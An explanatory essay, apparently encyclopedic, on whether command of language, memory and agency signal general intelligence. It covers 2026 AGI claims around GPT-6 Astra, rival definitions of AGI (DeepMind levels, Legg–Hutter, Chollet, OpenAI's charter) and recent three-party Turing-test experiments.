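# Language, memory and agentic reasoning as signs of approaching general intelligence

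## Why language, memory and agency are read as signs of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human breadth of cognitive ability, though definitions differ. People judging how close AGI is tend to look for signs, meaning observable abilities that they take as evidence of general intelligence. Three come up constantly: command of language, memory that lasts beyond a single conversation, and agency, the capacity to plan and act over many steps toward a goal.

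The question became a public dispute in September 2026. On 3 September OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Stratechery, 2026), recorded before the launch, he guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he linked this to Astra's training on 100,000 Nvidia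 chips.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, reviewed both claims within the week. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester reported the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026). It also faulted Marcus for helping to write a definition of AGI and then turning to a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

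Brockman's interview touches on the rationale for each of the three signs. The case for language comes from Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to replace the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a conversational test. A machine would count as intelligent if a human questioner could not tell it from a person. Brockman also recalled a less famous part of the paper, where Turing suggests building a "child machine" and teaching it by reward and punishment. Such a machine has to remember what it learns, so memory matters too. On agency, Brockman said that OpenAI's founders imagined in 2015 an AI that would see the pixels on a screen and work the keyboard and mouse, because such a system could address any sort of task. Fortune (2026) reported in its coverage of the Astra launch that Brockman saw this skill, computer use, as a possible start of the AGI era.

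### How language models and agents work

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function, that engineers train to predict text. Its behaviour depends on billions of internal numbers, the weights. Text enters the network as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word. Given a run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training compares this forecast with the token that actually came next in some existing document, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the actual token more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, which for a single token is

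$$-\log p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{tokens before it})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Pre-training repeats this over a vast body of text. A model can only put a high probability on the last word of "the capital of Australia is Canberra" if its weights encode some geography. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, also argues that predicting the next word requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

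To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. It can take into account only a limited stretch of text at a time, the context window, which holds the user's request, any documents supplied and whatever the model has written so far. Anything else it draws on has to come from its weights, which normally stay fixed once the model is in use, so its knowledge can become outdated. In *Write Things Down* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson describes how Anthropic's Claude kept urging him to wait for memory chips to get cheaper while he was planning a home server. The model's knowledge ended in January 2026, and prices had climbed steeply by August.

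Pre-training makes a model good at predicting text, but that is not enough to make it good at solving problems. Reinforcement learning partly closes this gap. The model tries many approaches to a task, a person or a program scores the results, and training changes the weights so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The score may depend only on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether a piece of software passes its tests, so nobody has to write out the correct steps in advance.

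An agent also needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes and selects what enters the context window. The harness places a goal and a list of tools in the context window, and the model writes an action, such as a web search or a change to a file. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next action. This loop repeats until the task ends. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, gives an invented example in *2026: This is AGI* (2026), in which a founder asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations. The agent searches job titles on LinkedIn, finds that titles reveal little, switches to conference talks, checks the speakers' posts on Twitter, drops candidates who have just changed jobs, and drafts an email to the one who remains. Agentic reasoning is reasoning spread over many such steps,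 with each result feeding the next decision.

Agents also give a model something like memory. Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic launched in early 2025, wrote extensive notes in text files and could read them into its context window later. Thompson calls this memory "in very crude form".

Because memory and agency belong partly to the harness, when someone claims that a model "is AGI", it is unclear which combination of parts the speaker means. The AGI Society ran into a related problem with Astra. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a famous open problem about fluid flow. But a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalize and verify it. The proof is therefore better evidence about what OpenAI is developing than about Astra.

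### The abilities as a sequence

Two influential documents arrange such abilities in a sequence. In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale for tracking its progress, which Bloomberg described in *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* (2024). In a January 2026 essay for Sequoia, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang break general intelligence into three ingredients and date the arrival of each. These ingredients correspond to OpenAI's first three levels.

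| OpenAI's level | What a system at that level does | Counterpart in the Sequoia essay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Converses in ordinary language | Knowledge, from pre-training (ChatGPT, 2022) |
| 2. Reasoners | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools | Reasoning, from extra computation at the time of answering (OpenAI's o1, late 2024) |
| 3. Agents | Spends several days taking actions for a user | Iteration, from agents that persist at long tasks (coding agents, around the start of 2026) |
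| 4. Innovators | Helps with invention | None |
| 5. Organizations | Does the work of an organization | None |

Huang's post on X compresses the same order into a phrase, "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years".

The match between the 2024 scale and the later products is probably partly a successful prediction, but OpenAI both wrote the scale and decided what to build next. At the meeting where its leaders presented the levels, they also demonstrated a research project that they thought showed human-like reasoning, so they already had a fair idea of what would reach the second level. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a riskier prediction that September when he said that reasoners would lead quickly to agents, as Maginative reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* (2024).

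OpenAI's five-level scale does not include AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether AGI was level 5, level 4 or some level above the list. Altman left the question open. By January 2025 he had told Bloomberg that each of the five levels would count as AGI to some people, according to press reports collected by the newsletter Enlightened Spectator. On that reading, the date of AGI's arrival depends on which of the five levels is chosen as the threshold.

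OpenAI had a financial interest in how AGI was defined. It planned to show the levels to investors, and Goldman pointed to a clause under which its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's licence would stop covering new technology. (Thompson suggested to Brockman in September 2026 that this clause had since gone.) Sequoia discloses its own interest. "We are investors", write Grady and Sonya Huang, who offer a "functional" definition of AGI as the ability to figure things out. By this definition, they call long-horizon agents, which keep working on a task for a long time, "functionally AGI". They urge founders to sell work instead of software, and list start-ups whose agents customers can supposedly hire already. They also concede that agents hallucinate, lose context and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach, and that they probably work reliably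 for about 30 minutes. Sequoia backs companies that sell such agents, so a definition that counts them as AGI despite these faults suits it.

Neither sequence includes memory as a stage. Sequoia's essay treats it only as a problem that harness designers work around by passing notes from one stretch of work to the next. Memory is central for Thompson, who defines AGI as AI that learns continuously. He does not call Astra AGI because its weights do not change with use. He considers the argument that AGI arrived with Claude Code in 2025 because written notes simulate learning, but decides that simulated learning does not count. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) accepts Thompson's definition but reports that his coding agent's folder of notes, 7 megabytes of small text files, already makes its memory "almost indistinguishable from learning". Brockman considers it a detail whether memory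 is in the weights or in a scratchpad, so long as the system can learn from its user and adapt.

### Four claims a sign can support

People who agree that an ability is a sign of general intelligence can still mean different things: that the ability is necessary for general intelligence, that it is sufficient, that the two occur together, or that the ability appears shortly before general intelligence does. Different evidence is relevant to each of these claims.

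Thompson's is a claim of necessity: without continuous learning, no AGI. Researchers at Google DeepMind make a broader one in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which, as Fortune (2026) reported in March, names ten cognitive faculties as essential, with reasoning, memory and learning among them. A necessary ability is most useful when a system lacks it, because its absence settles the question. Its presence settles much less. If every generally intelligent system has ability A, then by Bayes' rule

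$$P(\text{general} \mid A) = \frac{P(\text{general})}{P(A)}$$

Suppose someone gives a new system a 5% chance of being generally intelligent and an 80% chance of being fluent in language. Even if general intelligence requires fluency, finding that the system is fluent should raise the 5% only to 6.25%. The more common an ability becomes among AI systems, the weaker it is as evidence of general intelligence.

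Sufficiency is the bolder claim, that any system with the ability is generally intelligent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds something close to this about language. He told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it makes a much wider range of abilities possible, and in 2023 he and Peter Norvig announced on such grounds that AGI had arrived. Musser objects that language is a separate faculty in people, because patients with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. These cases are better evidence against necessity, since they show that people can think without language. Refuting sufficiency would require the reverse, fluent language with little general ability. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between language and general ability.

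Sequoia defines AGI as the ability to figure things out, so that ability is sufficient for AGI by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The dispute is then about whether this is a good definition of AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, takes AGI to mean matching all human cognitive capabilities. He told Information Age (2026) that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. One such failure would show that Astra's abilities are not sufficient for AGI in Walsh's sense, but it would not refute Sequoia's claim.

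A weaker claim is that the ability and general intelligence are correlated, so that systems with one are more likely to have the other. A correlation holds for a particular population, and much of the intuitive appeal of the three signs seems to come from the correlation among people. Grady and Sonya Huang argue this way when they write that generally intelligent people can work on their own for hours, correcting mistakes as they go, and that agents now do the same. Among people, long stretches of competent independent work probably do go with broad ability. Whether the same is true of machines is a separate empirical question, and there are old examples where such a correlation failed. Someone who could multiply eight-digit numbers instantly would strike most examiners as bright, but a pocket calculator does it with no other talent.

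Another claim is that an ability comes shortly before general intelligence. The OpenAI scale can be read this way, as can Brockman's spring 2026 remark, in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), that the debate over how far text models can go is over because they will go all the way to AGI. A precursor need not be part of intelligence, so the construction of giant data centres might also count as one. But the claim needs a date, since "shortly" could otherwise mean any length of time. Sequoia projects dates by assuming that the length of task agents can complete doubles about every seven months. On that assumption, agents would reliably finish a human expert's full day of work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century by 2037. These are dates for longer tasks, and they are dates for AGI only if long tasks require generality.

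Brockman's remarks at the launch of Astra move between these claims. If he means that computer use marks the start of the AGI era because a system that can operate any software can do any task, he is claiming that computer use is sufficient for AGI. But if the next model might be the one that crosses the threshold, computer use is a precursor, and Astra could have it without being AGI.

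## What "general" means in general intelligence

Whether a system that can operate any software is generally intelligent depends on what "general" means. Researchers and companies use the word in at least four senses. A system might be general because it does many things as well as people do, because it would succeed in almost any environment, because it learns new skills efficiently, or because it can do most paid work. Four cases help distinguish these senses: a pocket calculator, a program that masters any board game but can do nothing else, a human infant, and the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in a huge table.

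### Breadth and depth relative to people

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023; conference version Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024, *Position*) presents an influential scheme for comparing machines with people by performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. The tasks are non-physical and include learning new skills.

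Performance levels run from 0, for anything that is not AI, to 5. An "emerging" system (level 1) is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level applies to both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat leading professionals, is a virtuoso narrow system. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT rated only level 1.

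How broad a system's abilities are depends on how well it must do a task for that task to count. Suppose a system beats the median skilled adult on 90 of 100 equally important tasks but reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on only 30. It is general at the competent level but not at the expert level. The result also depends on how one counts tasks, since a pocket calculator can do billions of them if every multiplication is a separate task.

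*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, finds that the 2023 scheme needs to specify further how percentiles relate to levels. It adds that the scheme has no fixed procedure for changing its levels or choice of benchmarks, and that these decisions remain tied to Google DeepMind, which wrote it. Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), says that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The human standard also varies among the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), from Gary Marcus's, which requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, to one that requires a system to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

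In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade breadth without percentiles. Their scale has five grades, plus a zero for systems that cannot perform a task in any domain.

| Grade | What the agent can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to close relatives | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A group of closely related tasks with a common structure, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
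| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human cognition | None |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None |

Grouping tasks into domains keeps a calculator from counting as general just because it can do billions of different multiplications, which all share one structure. But the grades are coarse, so a chatbot from 2022 and a system that fell just short of covering most human cognitive domains would both be G.3.

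### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they surveyed psychologists' definitions and distilled them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

The symbols mean the following:

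- $\pi$ is the agent. It can be any rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.
- $V(\pi, \mu)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter only allow environments where the total can never exceed 1.
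- $E$ is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards.

In one of their environments, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess. The formula rewards this sort of adjustment across every computable environment.

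The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for each additional bit of description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. The weighting also reflects Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent in an unknown environment always faces this problem, because many hypotheses fit what it has seen. Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily so that agents that prefer simple hypotheses do better on average.

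An environment's complexity does not determine its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. This environment is easy, but it has a low weight because it is complex.

Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly. Establishing $K(\mu)$ would require ruling out every program shorter than the best one found. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. So one can find a short description of an environment but cannot, in general, prove that it is the shortest. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure only asymptotically computable, meaning that approximations can approach the true value but never reach it in finite time. To approximate it, Legg and Hutter suggested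 testing an agent in a random sample of environments and replacing $K$ with a measure of complexity that also counts running time.

The weights raise two more serious worries. First, they depend on the reference computer, since a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be small for very capable agents. Second, Occam's razor may be a poor basis for a definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Without it, the formula would still need weights, but there would be no obvious reason to choose these.

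### Chollet's efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that human intelligence is general only across the range of problems that people encounter, and he rejects the idea of a universal scale. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. They can pack shapes in two dimensions and, with more trouble, in three, but not in four. Chollet therefore ties intelligence to a stated scope of tasks, which for a human-like AI should be the human scope.

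His other departure is to separate intelligence from skill. Developers can "buy" skill at almost any fixed task, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the tasks are to generalize to. With slightly simplified notation, his formula is

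$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and $\omega_T$ is the value of doing so. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. The fraction contains the main idea, and each of its terms is relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

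- $P$ (priors) is the share of that solution that the system already has when training starts.
- $E$ (experience) is the amount of relevant information that training offers and the system has not yet absorbed, added up over all the steps.
- $GD$ (generalization difficulty) is the share of the solution that is still missing after one combines the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

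Suppose two systems reach the same score on a task whose shortest solution is 100 bits long. Both start with 20 of those bits, so $P = 0.2$, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both. Each trial offers 3 bits of relevant information. System A learns all 3 bits each time and needs ten trials, so it gets 30 bits of experience and $E = 0.3$. Its efficiency is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. System B learns so little from each trial that the next one still offers 3 bits it hasn't learned. After ten million trials it has had 30 million bits of experience, so $E = 300{,}000$ and its efficiency is about 0.0000017. An ordinary test would rate the two systems equal, but by Chollet's measure A is about 600,000 times more intelligent on this task.

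The formula counts information rather than trials, so if B had learned everything in the first ten trials, repeating them a million times would have added nothing to $E$. Building in the answer doesn't help either. If the designers of a system C supplied 99 of the 100 bits, C would have at most one bit left to work out. Its generalization difficulty would therefore be at most 0.01, and so would its efficiency (to two decimal places), however few trials it needed.

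Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's uses the length of shortest programs, so it can't be computed either. For practical testing, he recommends that test designers state what prior knowledge they assume, allow little practice and use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. His ARC puzzles are based on this idea, and ARC-AGI-3 is a recent successor to them.

Efficiency in acquiring skills is probably part of what people mean by intelligence, but it may not be all of it. A scholar who knows a great deal but has become slow to learn would score badly on a measure of this efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, grants that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

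### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures generality by the work done in the economy instead of by a psychologist's list of tasks. It appeals to companies and governments because it concerns how AI would affect jobs and output. It also seems more concrete than the other notions, but it is much vaguer than it first appears.

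The definition includes no measure of "most". One could count occupations, hours or wages, and the result would depend heavily on whether physical work is included. Measuring by wages has a further problem, because automation lowers the price of whatever it automates. Suppose machines can do work worth 60% of all wages, and competition then cuts the price of that work to a tenth. If people keep buying the same amount of everything, the machines' share of the total falls from 60% to 6/46, or about 13%, even though their abilities have not changed. A fixed reference year would solve this, but then the definition would be about the economy of that year. If that year were 1800, for example, most people's work would be farm work, much of which machines can already do.

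The plural "systems" is another problem, because a thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job, could together meet the definition without any one of them being general. To describe general intelligence, the definition has to mean a single system that does most of those jobs better than people.

A system can also be capable without being widely used. According to The Decoder, the DeepMind levels classify systems only by whether they can do the tasks, not by real-world deployment. Under the levels, tests should also reflect work of social and artistic value as well as economic value. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a general technology transforms a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and leads to complementary inventions. So a system could qualify as AGI under the charter while having little effect on the economy for some time, and low adoption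 would be weak evidence that it does not qualify.

### The hard cases

| | Breadth and depth | Universal intelligence | Efficiency in acquiring skills | Economic definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Superhuman at one thing | Very low | Zero | Fails |
| Board-game program | G.2 | Low | Depends on how it learns | Fails |
| Infant | Very low | Unclear | Probably high | Fails |
| Lookup-table machine | High for anything done in text | High if the table is large enough | Zero | Passes for work done in text |

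The calculator is not general under any of the four notions, but the reasons differ. For Chollet, it is not general because it never learns. It starts with the complete method for multiplication, so it has nothing left to generalize to. He makes the same point about a sorting algorithm that has been proven correct. It handles every list of numbers, but it does not generalize, because its success on every list was known in advance.

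Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, a very low score because chess is a complex environment with a tiny weight and the machine fails everywhere else. They rank it below an agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. A program that plays every board game would score higher because it succeeds in more environments, but it would still fail in some trivially simple ones. Chollet would judge it by how efficiently it learns a new game. If it needs millions of practice games each time, it is inefficient even within its own domain. If it reads the rules and plays well after a few rounds, it is highly intelligent within the scope of board games but has no intelligence outside it. That judgment also depends heavily on how one defines a board game, since many planning problems could be redesigned as board games.

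These notions of general intelligence differ most when applied to an infant. An infant can do almost nothing that a skilled adult can, and nobody would pay for its work, yet within a few years it will learn to walk, talk and count from far less experience than machines usually need. Chollet attributes this partly to innate assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space. He counts these as prior knowledge, so a fair comparison would give a machine similar assumptions. Legg and Hutter conclude that whether a child is as intelligent as an adult depends on the time scale. Under their formula, an infant would miss the reward in environments that give it immediately, but might do well in those that give it after years of learning. They are unsure how high even an adult would score.

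Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass Turing's conversational test without any intelligence. His imagined machine contains a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. Nobody could build it, because even a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows $10^{300}$ possible sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Legg and Hutter accept that the same objection applies to $\Upsilon$ and to any other measure based only on behaviour. But if a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, they do not care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table.

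Chollet's measure of intelligence depends on how a system came by its abilities. He says that a chatbot with a hand-written answer to each question displays only the intelligence of the engineer who wrote it. A lookup table with a reply for every possible conversation is the same thing on a larger scale, and it scores zero because its starting state already contains the whole solution. But the table also covers conversations in which someone teaches the machine a new card game and it plays better with each round. To the person teaching it, it would look exactly like a fast learner. Scoring the table and a fast learner differently requires knowing how they work or where their abilities came from, which a test of behaviour alone cannot reveal. This makes language models difficult to judge, because their training data is so large that it is often hard to know whether a given problem is new to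 them.

### What each notion makes of the three signs

On the breadth view, command of language is the most impressive of the three signs, because people do so many cognitive tasks in words. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a G.3 for generality based on conversation alone, two grades above AlphaGo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets the same grade, although it scores higher on autonomy, the complexity of the goals it can pursue and its power to affect its surroundings. They treat memory as a way for an agent to pursue more complex goals, not as an addition to its breadth. Morris and colleagues also keep autonomy separate from generality. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe agency along five dimensions (interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time), with no separate dimension for breadth. So on the breadth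 view, an agent can become much better at acting independently without becoming more general, unless the list of tasks includes long projects.

Language adds nothing in itself to an agent's universal intelligence score, since the symbols that pass between agent and environment need not be words. Memory and planning raise the score, as Legg and Hutter show with toy agents. One environment rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one, so only an agent with a record of its last action can exploit this. In another environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then receive sixteen times as much for sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward will normally stay at the bottom, while one that adds up the next two will climb. Memory and planning count towards general intelligence because each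 helps in many environments.

If general intelligence is judged by how efficiently a system acquires skills, learning is the important sign. Fluent language alone is weak evidence, because a model may have needed an enormous amount of text to acquire it. Chollet wanted tests of general intelligence to exclude reading, writing and other acquired knowledge. Memory counts as a sign if the system uses it to acquire new skills, rather than just to store more facts. Chollet's formalism also separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, such as a trained network in use. By that standard, a language model with fixed weights is the product of an intelligent process, and any intelligence of its own would have to show in what it learns from its context window or its notes. Thompson declines to call Astra AGI for a similar reason, but does not ask how efficient the learning is.

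The economic definition favours agency, and the charter's phrase "highly autonomous" makes it an explicit requirement. Most jobs consist of long sequences of actions with interruptions and mistakes to correct, so a system that only answers questions leaves much of the work to the person asking. Language helps because much office work is reading and writing, and memory helps because employees need to remember what happened on previous days. Brockman's emphasis on computer use makes the most sense on this definition, since people do so much paid work with software. To meet the definition, a system would also have to do that work better than they do.

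## Command of language

Language was the first of the three signs that anyone proposed to test in a machine. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, quote Turing's reason for choosing conversation: it can bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor". A judge can ask for a sonnet, a chess move and a sum within a few minutes, so the judge should soon detect a machine with one narrow talent. Turing therefore chose conversation as a way to test many abilities besides language.

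Turing adapted his test from a parlour game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a man and a woman, and the man pretends to be the woman. He put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that by about the year 2000 judges would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this figure was a separate forecast and not part of the criterion for passing.

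### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, announced their main result in March 2025 and published it in full in May 2026. Each judge used a split screen to message two witnesses at once, one a person and the other an AI system. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They took turns as judges and human witnesses and played 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

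The three-party format matters because in a two-party test, where the judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human, judges who call almost everyone human will let almost any machine pass. The largest two-party test had over 1.5 million players and two-minute chats. *Who are you?* reports that players were right in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of those against a bot. In a three-party test, exactly one of the two witnesses is human, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. If judges choose the machine in half the games, they cannot tell it from a person. In earlier three-party tests, judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

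Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and Llama 3.1 from Meta, each with two prompts. For comparison, they included the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

| AI witness | Persona prompt | Time limit | Games in which judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
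| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 15 minutes | 17% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human more often than the real people it competed against, both among undergraduates (69%) and in the Prolific group (76%). Judges spotted ELIZA far more often than chance, so they were not just guessing. Five minutes might still be too short to expose a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran the 15-minute version with 205 new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Conversations were nearly three times as long, and judges still could not pick out the models.

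### What the persona prompt implies

The persona prompt told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The shorter prompt said only that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. Both prompts also included recent news and other facts that the human participants would know.

GPT-4.5 had the same weights under both prompts, yet the persona raised its success rate from 36% to 73%. A few lines about slang probably didn't double its intelligence. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that a language model with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into the weights. This is a good defence of the claim that a machine passed the test, but it does less to show that the test measures intelligence.

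Bergen drew a narrower conclusion in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". A later three-party test in Finnish weakens this point. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players got and asked it to write its own prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They expected it to fail because Finnish is rare in training data and everyday Finnish differs sharply from the written language. In 36 games, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

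Segersven and Henttonen decided in advance that the model would pass if its judges did not differ significantly from chance, which is a fairly easy standard to meet with so few games. Their score, the number of right verdicts minus wrong ones divided by the number of games, was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. At the upper end, judges would be right about twice as often as they were wrong. The Finnish result is therefore good evidence that current models no longer need a researcher to invent their persona, but weaker evidence that Finns can't tell the models from people.

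### What the judges were judging

Turing imagined questions about mathematics, chess and poetry. Jones and Bergen found that judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges most often cited the witness's writing style as the reason for their verdict. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they decided that a witness was human because it didn't know something an AI would know.

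Style was an even worse guide in Finland, where judges who relied on slang, grammar or typing errors were wrong more often than right. Judges who probed the known weaknesses of language models or looked for a personal history did better. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, which depends partly on how well the judges know what to look for. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

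Jones and Bergen also think that the test now measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human. That explains how a machine told to play an introverted 19-year-old can beat real people, who were given no such instruction, at seeming human. It also explains why GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program. Some judges took ELIZA for the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

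They do not accept that the models won by superficial tricks. They argue that a machine can lose because of bad style but needs more than good style to win, since it has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. This is only partly convincing, because a machine could win on style and personality alone if most judges look mainly at those, and few of these judges checked anything else.

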